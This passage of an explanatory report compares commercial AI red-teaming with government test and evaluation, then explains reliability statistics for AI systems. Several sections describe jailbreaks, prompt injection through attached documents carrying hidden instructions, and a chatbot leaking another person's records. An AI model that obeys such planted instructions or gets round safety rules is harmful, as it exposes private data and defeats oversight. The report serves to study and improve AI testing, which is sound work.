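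The red team reports weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the product, who make the repairs. In the video case, they updated the old software and isolated it from the network. Engineers can't fix a weakness in a model by replacing a faulty line of code, but they can retrain the model or put filters around it, and then the red team attacks again. Microsoft's Phi-3 language models went through several such rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect any number of rounds to make a model perfectly secure. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

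### What the company publishes

The public usually learns about these exercises from a system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one covering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored far higher than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Fable 5 has filters that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to Opus 4.8, so it scored about the same as that model. Anthropic's staff and outside testers also red-teamed the safeguards.

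OpenAI describes a similar programme in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. Staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The company then works on fixes, and regression tests check that Astra resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

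The gap is good evidence that the newer model is harder to break with attacks of this kind, but much weaker evidence about how Astra will behave for a government office that is not trying to break it.

### Forty failures in a thousand attempts

Suppose a veterans' agency is considering a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. The vendor's red team makes 1,000 hostile attempts to extract another person's records, and 40 succeed. One confirmed success would have been enough to prove that the weakness exists, but the results don't show that the chatbot will leak records in 4 percent of its conversations with veterans.

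The 4 percent depends on what the testers chose to try. Suppose 30 of the 40 successes came from one trick that they tried 50 times, and the other 10 came from 950 assorted attempts. The trick works 60 percent of the time, and everything else works about 1 percent of the time. If the testers had tried the trick another 500 times, they would have recorded about 340 successes in 1,500 attempts, or 23 percent, against the same chatbot. Feffer and colleagues describe similar behavior among crowd workers who were short of time and kept returning to one area of risk because harmful output was easy to get there.

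Veterans asking about a pension don't use the trick, so their rate of leaks may be zero. They may also run into a fault that the red team never looked for, such as a wrong deadline for anyone who served in two branches. If 6 percent of them ask about that deadline, the failure rate in ordinary use is at least 6 percent, and the red team's figures don't include those failures. To estimate the rate, the agency would have to sample ordinary questions, check the answers and give a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences between samples.

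But 4 percent is too low for a determined attacker. If each try is independent, someone who knows the trick and tries it three times has about a 94 percent chance of getting the records.

Suppose the agency samples 10,000 ordinary questions, and a corrected version of the chatbot answers 9,900 of them properly. That 99 percent score is a fair estimate of how well it will do on an average day. But none of the veterans who asked them attached a document with hidden instructions, so the chatbot would get the same score whether it ignored such a document or responded by disclosing a stranger's medical history. An average weights each flaw by how often it comes up in the sample, but an attacker who finds a flaw can trigger it every time.

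### The two practices compared

| | Commercial red-teaming | Government test and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can someone make this system fail or do harm? | Does this system do the job we need, in the conditions of use? |
| Standard | The company's own safety and security policies | A written requirement tied to a mission |
| Choice of cases | Whatever seems likely to break the system | Cases that represent the conditions of use, including hard ones |
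| Setting | A test interface or the finished product | Laboratory first, then the field, with typical users |
| Independence | Mostly the company's staff, plus outsiders it invites | A test organisation separate from the programme's managers |
| Access | Wide for staff, often narrow for outsiders | Whatever the contract secures |
| Reporting | A selection of results in a system card | A report to the officials who decide, and to Congress for some programmes |
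| After a failure | Fixes or new safeguards, usually followed by release | Fixes and a retest, limits on use, or a refusal to buy |

The right-hand column describes what the rules intend, but practice can differ. In the case of the Javelin missile, the services strongly resisted another test. The left-hand column covers only red-teaming, though companies also do other kinds of testing.

The government's standard isn't always the better one, because a tester who works from a requirement can overlook a harm it doesn't mention. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming is "not safety benchmarking" for much the same reason. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, measures harms that somebody has already defined. In one operation they connected a language model to speech software and showed that the combination could run a telephone scam from start to finish. Someone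 designing a test around the model's official purpose would have had no reason to include that.

Companies' own red teams also have better access than government testers. The Army's testers had to get the drone's training data written into a contract, whereas a developer's red team works for the owner of the model. Outside red-teamers get less access. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowd workers could reach the models only through a standard API, while invited experts sometimes received versions without safety guardrails.

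Government testing has a clearer advantage in its setting, because operational testing involves real users, who do things that people imitating them would not think of. Microsoft's testers attack whole products, which is better than attacking a model alone, and they sometimes pretend to be ordinary users. But a security engineer playing a tired claims officer doesn't have the officer's caseload, habits or half-remembered training.

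Independence matters most when the results are bad. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outside testers may be more willing to do so but usually have no power to block it. Pentagon testers don't make the final decision either, but they report to people who have some freedom to say no and who are not chosen by the developer.

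### Is red-teaming a part of TEVV?

Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, would object to treating red-teaming and test and evaluation as separate categories. In *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post from November 2024, they argue that AI red-teaming is one part of AI TEVV, and that AI TEVV is part of the testing that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. They warn AI evaluators against "reinventing the wheel" and setting up a parallel process.

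They dispute that AI differs from other software in bringing new dangers to safety, having to cope with unfamiliar inputs, and being unpredictable. Flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. The software in a car's brakes must also cope with unfamiliar inputs, such as when the road is slick or a pedestrian steps out. Ordinary programs also have faults that come and go, for instance when two operations occasionally run in the wrong order.

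CISA's classification is persuasive because the results of red-teaming can feed into an evaluation. It is also practical because an agency that already tests its software for security holes has people and procedures it can adapt.

The claim that only technical details differ is harder to accept. An engineer who finds a timing fault can, with effort, trace it to particular code and correct it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team tests for both traditional security flaws and harmful model replies, write that the security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable. When a model gives a harmful reply, however, they may not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or what other prompts would have the same effect.

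Spring and Bawa also define AI red-teaming as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude much of the work of Microsoft's own red team.

### Clinicians as a red team

The Pentagon's CDAO has run an exercise that doesn't fit neatly into either commercial red-teaming or test and evaluation. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public evaluations of AI, conducted the exercise with the Defense Health Agency. When the CDAO announced the end of the pilot in January 2025, it said the pilot had found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (Nextgov, *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*, 2025).

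The participants had the kind of expertise that the eventual users would have, and they worked on specific tasks, as in an operational test. But they produced a list of faults, as in a red-team exercise. The total of about four findings per person is hard to interpret without knowing how long they worked, because it might be alarming after an hour but reassuring after a week. The 800 findings were also described only as "potential", so it is unclear how many could have hurt a patient. And a list of faults cannot establish whether clinicians treat people better with the chatbot than without it.

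CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) adds that the department expected to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. This may be the best use for them, because every later product can then be tested on a mistake that one clinician happened to provoke. The tests become less useful once vendors learn what the cases are.

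The CDAO also mixes the two practices in its everyday tools. The software it offers military testers, listed in its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, includes a library of adversarial attacks alongside programs for splitting datasets and measuring drift.

### One set of applications, tested three ways

NIST went further and put the same applications through several kinds of test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do one or more of three jobs: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip.

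These are deliberately harmless stand-ins. In the tester instructions that NIST (2025) published with the results, a spoiler represents private or dangerous information, a forbidden ingredient risks such as harmful bias, and an imaginary landmark confident false statements.

NIST used a fixed list of prompts for the model test. The meal planner got eight, including requests for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for a guest with coeliac disease and for under $50. Red teamers tried to break each application's guardrails, the rules on what it may and may not tell the user. Field testers used the applications for their ordinary purpose until they had what they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire.

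NIST counted a guardrail as broken if the application released something forbidden or withheld something permitted. That is stricter than a test that counts only leaks, which an application could pass by refusing every request.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could apply to join the red team, and that 457 people enrolled. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) based the published scores on ratings from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, together with expert labels on 196 sessions. They converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

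| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

On the fixed prompts alone, the travel planner looked almost faultless and the meal planner looked poor. People who used the meal planner, including those trying to break it, had a much better experience. Greenberg and colleagues offer several explanations. The users may have missed errors that the experts caught, the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The sample was also small. Each application's overall score was the highest of its three results, so that handful of prompts determined the meal planner's final score.

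The television guide did worst with ordinary users. Typically, they strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers but were lukewarm about how helpful, complete and satisfying its answers were. A red team looking for spoilers would have little reason to notice that the answers weren't very useful.

The pilot's results are imprecise. The scores come without a margin of error, and NIST warns against using them to compare one application with another. Even the experts struggled to judge whether an application had broken its guardrail. In the first, uncalibrated round of labels, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The pilot is decent evidence that the three methods can disagree, but much weaker evidence about which of them to believe. NIST has continued with the approach and published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

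Companies evidently aren't the only ones that choose which results to publish. In a follow-up exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to break them. The results were never made public, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Kennedy and colleagues later described the design of the exercise, but named its sponsor only as an undisclosed US government partner.

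### Security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on red-teaming. They examined 104 research papers and six exercises, most of which companies ran on models such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, and found that people used "red-teaming" to describe very different activities. Crowd workers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers mentioned six or seven months of work before a release. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output. All six revealed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

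They worry that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval. A company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without disclosing what the testers looked for, what they found or what anyone fixed. Feffer and colleagues write that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people more than they protect them.

Their criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. They doubt that an outsider can conclude much from the fact that red-teaming took place, and the evidence supports them on this point. But they accept that companies may use it effectively in private, and they could study only what companies had disclosed. They found that in all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

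The replies mostly accept this and propose fixes. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still treats red-teaming as an important way to evaluate AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it a small part of the necessary toolset and proposes extending it from models to the way organisations govern them. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), from MITRE, which runs research centres for the government, urges the government to red-team its own AI systems regularly throughout their lives, because new weaknesses will keep appearing.

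Kennedy and colleagues recommend open public exercises in response to the complaint that in-house teams are too uniform and test for harms the developer chooses. Examples include the ARIA exercise and one in Singapore that tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which organised these events, so their support is to be expected. Public recruitment probably does widen the range of faults that testers find, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on them.

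Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, which may be the most useful remedy. The questions include which version of the model they are testing, what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the report, and who is responsible for the fixes. Written answers to all of them would amount to something close to a test plan and would make the results much more useful to a government evaluator.

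Their finding that red-teaming never stopped a release is also out of date. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's large increase in capabilities, so the company was not simply withdrawing a product that a red team had broken. The case does show that testing can change a company's decision, although Anthropic made that decision itself, by its own rules.

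### How far the contrast holds

By 2026 no leading developer relied on red-teaming alone. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five evaluations of cyber capability, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a cyber range, a practice network for attacks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic monitored outputs outside staged tests and reported that one kind of unwanted behaviour had appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of them. A red team could not have produced that figure, because it depends on counting how often the behaviour appeared when nobody was attacking the model. Some developers also write safety cases, which resemble the assurance case for the drone.

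These additions weaken several rows of the comparison, especially those on the choice of cases and on independence, but they affect the row on standards less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security laboratory outside OpenAI, reports that the average success rate on a set of simulated cyber operations rose from 27 percent to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. For a company worried about misuse, that rise is a reason for stronger safeguards, but a military unit that wants help finding flaws in its own networks might see it as a reason to use the model. The unit would still have to find out whether its analysts work better with the model on their own systems and under their own rules.

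The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, told NIST that safeguards can make a finished system behave differently from the model inside it, and that some risks can be evaluated properly only in a particular application. Evaluating those risks is validation, which a developer can't do in its own offices.

Government testers are adopting commercial red-teaming methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models at NIST, uses red-teaming competitions to judge how secure AI systems are. The Pentagon's manual already requires live-fire testers to attack a model and its data. Companies and governments now share most techniques, but a government also tests whether a system meets its own needs, and can decide not to buy it.

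Fable 5 shows why a buyer can't rely on the developer's results alone. An agency might see Mythos 5's scores for writing exploits and buy Fable 5 for defensive work that needs the same skill. Because of Fable 5's filters, the agency would get roughly the performance of Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains this in the system card, but an agency that tested the version it meant to use on its own tasks would find out even if nobody there had read the card.

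## How is reliability measured, and how much testing does it take?

An agency that tests a system on its own tasks gets counts of right and wrong answers. To judge reliability from these, it has to choose a measure that fits the job and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Suppose a coast guard wants a model to search aerial photographs of the sea for life rafts. The figures in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

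### Measures of performance

One photograph in 1,000 shows a raft. The model raises an alarm on 95 percent of the photographs that show one and, by mistake, on 1 percent of those that don't. Over 100,000 photographs, the results are:

| | Raft in the photograph | No raft |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 999 false alarms |
| No alarm | 5 misses | 98,901 correct rejections |

Testers usually summarise such a table with a few ratios:

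| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all photographs | 99.0% |
| Recall | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | 1% |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 8.7% |

Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real. Photographs without a raft outnumber those with one by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are rafts. The accuracy figure doesn't show this, and it wouldn't for the drone's vehicle detector either.

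Precision also depends on the mix of photographs in the test. If half of the vendor's test photographs showed rafts, the same model would have 99 percent precision, and the vendor could truthfully report that figure. An agency therefore needs to know how common targets were in the test and how common they will be in use.

As with the drone's boxes, whether a precision of 9 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. An analyst who checks 1,094 photographs instead of 100,000, and still finds 95 of the 100 rafts, saves a great deal of time. If every alarm launched a helicopter, the coast guard would fly 999 missions to places with no raft. To raise precision to 80 percent without lowering recall, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one in 4,200 empty photographs.

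Most detectors give each photograph a confidence score, and the operator sets the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold finds more rafts but causes more false alarms. Some testers combine precision and recall into a single number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model with 95 percent recall and 50 percent precision has the same F1 score as a model with 50 percent recall and 95 percent precision, but the second model misses ten times as many rafts. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook warns that decision makers rarely consider two such models equally good.

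Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a perfectly calibrated model, 90 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. If the coast guard's model raises 200 alarms with 90 percent confidence and only 150 show a raft, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. To get one figure for the whole model, testers sort its answers into bands by confidence and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

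calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

A model can have good recall and poor calibration, which matters if an operator uses the confidence score to decide which alarms to check first.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, and it has no single agreed formula. One simple measure is the score in changed conditions divided by the score in ordinary ones. If recall is 95 percent on a calm sea and 76 percent among whitecaps, the ratio is 0.8. Another is the lowest score in any condition tested. Both measures depend on which conditions the tester thought to include. Developers can train a model to do better in its worst cases, but the Department of Defense notes that this usually lowers average performance somewhat.

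### What a score can support

The coast guard floats a raft at sea 50 times, and the model finds it 45 times. That is 90 percent, but a model with a true recall of 85 percent would sometimes do as well by luck. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One good method, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which the gap between p and the observed 0.90 is no more than

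1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 50)

Solving for p gives an interval from about 79 to 96 percent. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true recall. With 450 finds in 500 trials, the interval shrinks to 87 to 92 percent. Ten times as many trials make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width falls with the square root of the number of trials.

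Many people take a shortcut and substitute the observed rate for p in the formula. For 45 out of 50, this gives 82 to 98 percent, which is a bit optimistic. For 50 out of 50, it gives 100 percent with no uncertainty, which is absurd. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper that advises against using the theorem for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

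Published AI tests often have uncertainty intervals wide enough to matter. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) ran AI agents on samples from several larger benchmarks because running them on every task was too expensive. Typical intervals ranged from plus or minus 1 to 14 percentage points. With an interval of plus or minus 14 points, a buyer could not tell a system that succeeds 60 percent of the time from one that succeeds 70 percent.

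A requirement should therefore state whether the score itself or the bottom of its interval must reach the threshold. The compressed detector on the scouts' drone found 903 of 1,000 vehicles against a requirement of 90 percent. The score's interval runs from 88 to 92 percent, so the detector passes if only the score must reach 90 percent but fails if the bottom of the interval must.

### When nothing goes wrong

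For some failures, an agency wants a rate so low that a test may not produce any. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which a perfect run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

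p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.75 ÷ n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

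A computer can run 3,000 photographs through a model in minutes. At half an hour each, 3,000 trials at sea would take 1,500 hours, or about 188 eight-hour days, which is one reason agencies rely heavily on stored data and simulation.

A system also has to be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, it will get through 300 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,850. Testers may therefore be tempted to repeat the test after a failure. A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of a perfect run, but a 14 percent chance of at least one perfect run in three attempts. Testers who report only the successful attempt therefore overstate the evidence that the system meets the threshold.

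### Why 300 trials may be worth 77

The rule of three requires independent trials, but field trials seldom are independent. If the coast guard ran its 300 trials over ten days, the 30 trials on any one day would have much the same light, waves and camera crew. Thirty successes on one day would therefore provide less information than 30 successes on 30 different days.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the loss:

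effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With 30 trials a day and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials provide as much information as about 77 independent ones. A run with no failures would rule out failure rates above roughly 4 percent, compared with 1 percent if all 300 were independent. If the coast guard spread the same 300 trials over 100 days, they would be equivalent to about 250 independent trials. Sending a crew out on 100 days costs more, so test schedules tend to fit the trials into fewer days, even though this provides weaker evidence.

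Statisticians in defence testing handle day-to-day variation with mixed-effects models. The simplest kind gives each day its own deviation from the overall average. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, this lets testers account for differences between days and still generalise beyond the few days they observed. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty from testing on so few days, but the method can't replace testing on more days.

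The same problem affects tests of chatbots. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers that cover only 30 questions. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, running it on the same photograph 300 times counts as a single trial.

The 300 trials also cover a mixture of conditions, and the 1 percent limit applies only to the average over that mixture. If ten of the trials took place in fog and all succeeded, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 26 percent. To establish the 1 percent limit for fog, the coast guard needs 300 trials in fog, plus another 300 for each other condition where it wants the same assurance.

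### Testing combinations of conditions

A model may also fail under a combination of conditions that it can handle separately, such as fog at dusk. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) notes that accidents involve several conditions at once, and gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. Ten factors, such as light, weather and height, with three levels each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take almost 18 million trials.

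Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all of them. Four factors at three levels have 81 combinations, but the nine tests below include every possible pair of settings:

| Test | Light | Weather | Sea | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Calm | Low |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Choppy | Medium |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Rough | High |
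| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Choppy | High |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Rough | Low |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Calm | Medium |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Rough | Medium |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Calm | High |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Choppy | Low |

Fog occurs once with each kind of light, once with each kind of sea and once at each height, and the same is true of every other setting. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the smallest number of tests for ten factors at three levels. Those 14 tests cover all 405 pairs of settings, whereas testing every combination would take 59,049 tests.

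The argument for testing only pairs of values, or slightly larger combinations, comes from ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40 percent of the failures in one web server. Combinations of two values caused another 30 percent, and almost 90 percent of failures needed three values or fewer. Tests that covered every pair would have included the conditions behind about 70 percent of the failures.

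The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems lists combinatorial testing among the scientific advances that operational tests should use, and NIST and Virginia Tech run a joint project, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. Testers can also apply the method to an existing dataset by calculating what share of the possible pairs of conditions appears in it. A set of 10,000 photographs may contain none taken in fog at dusk, in which case a system's average score on the set doesn't reflect how it performs in those conditions.

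Ten factors have 3,240 possible combinations of three settings, and the 14 tests can include at most 1,680 of them. None of the nine tests in the table has a flight over a rough sea in rain at night. Testers must also divide continuous quantities into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains, so a model that works at 100 and 300 metres may go untested at 200. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that small changes in a learned model's input can cause large changes in its output.

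A more basic limit is that each combination gets only one trial, which a model that fails occasionally will probably pass. Covering arrays are good at finding faults that appear every time certain conditions occur together, as many ordinary software bugs do. An AI model often fails only some of the time under the same conditions, so testers need to repeat the trials, and the array saves less testing. Factors that nobody listed, such as a sheen of oil on the water, are left out. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised attempts to apply combinatorial coverage to deep learning. Combinatorial coverage seems a sensible way to choose test conditions and find gaps in a dataset, but a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

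### When the field differs from the test

Every calculation so far relies on the assumption that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Distribution shift can break that assumption in several ways.

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. If rafts become ten times rarer, the coast guard's model keeps its 95 percent recall, but its precision drops below 1 percent. Testers who know the new mix can correct for it by reweighting the score in each condition, as with the vehicles under camouflage nets. Sometimes the inputs are new, such as ice floes that no test photograph contained, and testers have no score to reweight. The right answer can also change. A chatbot that correctly explained a benefit rule in May gives wrong advice in June if the legislature has amended the rule.

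In NIST's ARIA pilot, the travel planner's risk score more than tripled between the fixed prompts and ordinary use, and the television guide's nearly doubled, although so few people took part that chance could account for some of the rise. The meal planner's score fell, so an agency can't adjust every laboratory score by a standard amount. NIST plans to develop ways to assess robustness in a wider range of contexts and to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final scores.

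Operators who lack correct answers to check a deployed system against can use the model's confidence as a rough substitute. Robust Intelligence's *Test Descriptions*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes a model that was 85 percent accurate on its reference data. On new data, only 55 percent of its predictions were above a chosen confidence threshold, so the tool estimates an accuracy of 55 percent and raises a warning. This works only if the model's confidence falls along with its performance, so a model that mistakes ice floes for rafts with complete confidence will not trigger the warning.

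Operators can also compare recent inputs with the test data, but the Department of Defense notes that this may require recording equipment that no single mission needs. Someone has to request that equipment while engineers are still designing the system. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of such monitoring, and NIST describes a growing need for it in government and business.

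### Average and consistent performance

Two chatbots can each answer 90 percent of an agency's questions correctly but differ in reliability. One might always get the same 90 questions in 100 right and fail the other ten, while the other gets each question wrong a tenth of the time, at random. If four people ask the same question, the chance that all four get the right answer is 90 percent on average with the first chatbot and 66 percent (0.9^4) with the second. The agency could find the ten questions the first chatbot fails and route them to staff. It could not do this with the second, because its errors can occur on any question.

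*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for 18 models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

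Each question's scores are estimated from its six answers. If five are right, the single-try score is 83 percent. Only five of the 15 possible sets of four answers leave out the wrong one, so the score for four correct answers in a row is 33 percent. The chance of at least one correct answer in four is 100 percent. A vendor could make a product look better by quoting the last figure, which is a common way to report what a model can do.

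If a model failed each question independently 3 percent of the time, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61 percent of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their errors cluster in certain questions. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, and most families that produced failures did so through a single variant. Testing one wording of a question therefore gives limited information about how a model will handle the other wordings.

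Requiring consistency also separates models that look similar on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure. Consistency also depends on a model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks. If an agency tests a model at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, the test doesn't measure the reliability of the system in use.

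These figures probably understate how consistent the models would be in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrong. Individual volunteers working without tools also made mistakes. They got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, and nobody measured whether they would get the same question right 16 times.

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, show a similar pattern. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79 percent of single test runs gave the same verdict on all three repetitions, although average scores hardly changed between repetitions (correlation of at least 0.98). Such averages are good enough for ranking products, but the agent handles a person's case in a single run, so the result for that person may depend on the run. Researchers at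 Princeton tested 14 models in more than 500 runs and scored them on twelve measures of reliability. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to take such findings into account.

### Which questions does the average stand for?

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released for comment in January 2026, sets out practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. It acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective but recommends them to organisations short of time or expertise. A companion report published in February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do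 on all the similar questions the test might have included.

The distinction changes the size of the uncertainty. Suppose an agency asks a chatbot n questions, r times each. For generalized accuracy, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is roughly

(variance between questions ÷ n) + (variance within questions ÷ (n × r))

Repeating the questions shrinks only the second term. For benchmark accuracy, the first term drops out because the questions are fixed, so enough repetition can reduce the uncertainty almost to nothing. An agency nearly always wants generalized accuracy, because the public will ask questions that are not on the test. It should therefore spend its money on more questions before more repetitions, unless it specifically wants to measure consistency. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a vendor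 with the higher score may not have the better product.

Keller and colleagues recommend a relative of the mixed-effects models used in weapons testing. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the computer estimates both from the results. Keller's team tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but required more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. According to NIST's *New Report*, the models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, they tended to answer any one question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, they were more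 likely to change their answer to the same question, which makes that task harder to hand over to a model safely despite the similar average.

All these methods assume that the answers are marked correctly. Thousands of free-text answers are too many for people to mark, so testers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found that a judge's scores can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. Shuffling the order and averaging the scores usually works for ranking, but it can give misleading conclusions about the difference in quality between two groups. Kelly and colleagues had a second model check the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3 percent of them as possibly right. That error is small, but the questions had short, definite answers, and benefits advice would be harder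 to mark. If a judge wrongly fails 2 percent of good answers, a flawless chatbot will appear to fail 2 percent of the time, however many questions the agency asks.

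## How is the security of an AI system tested?

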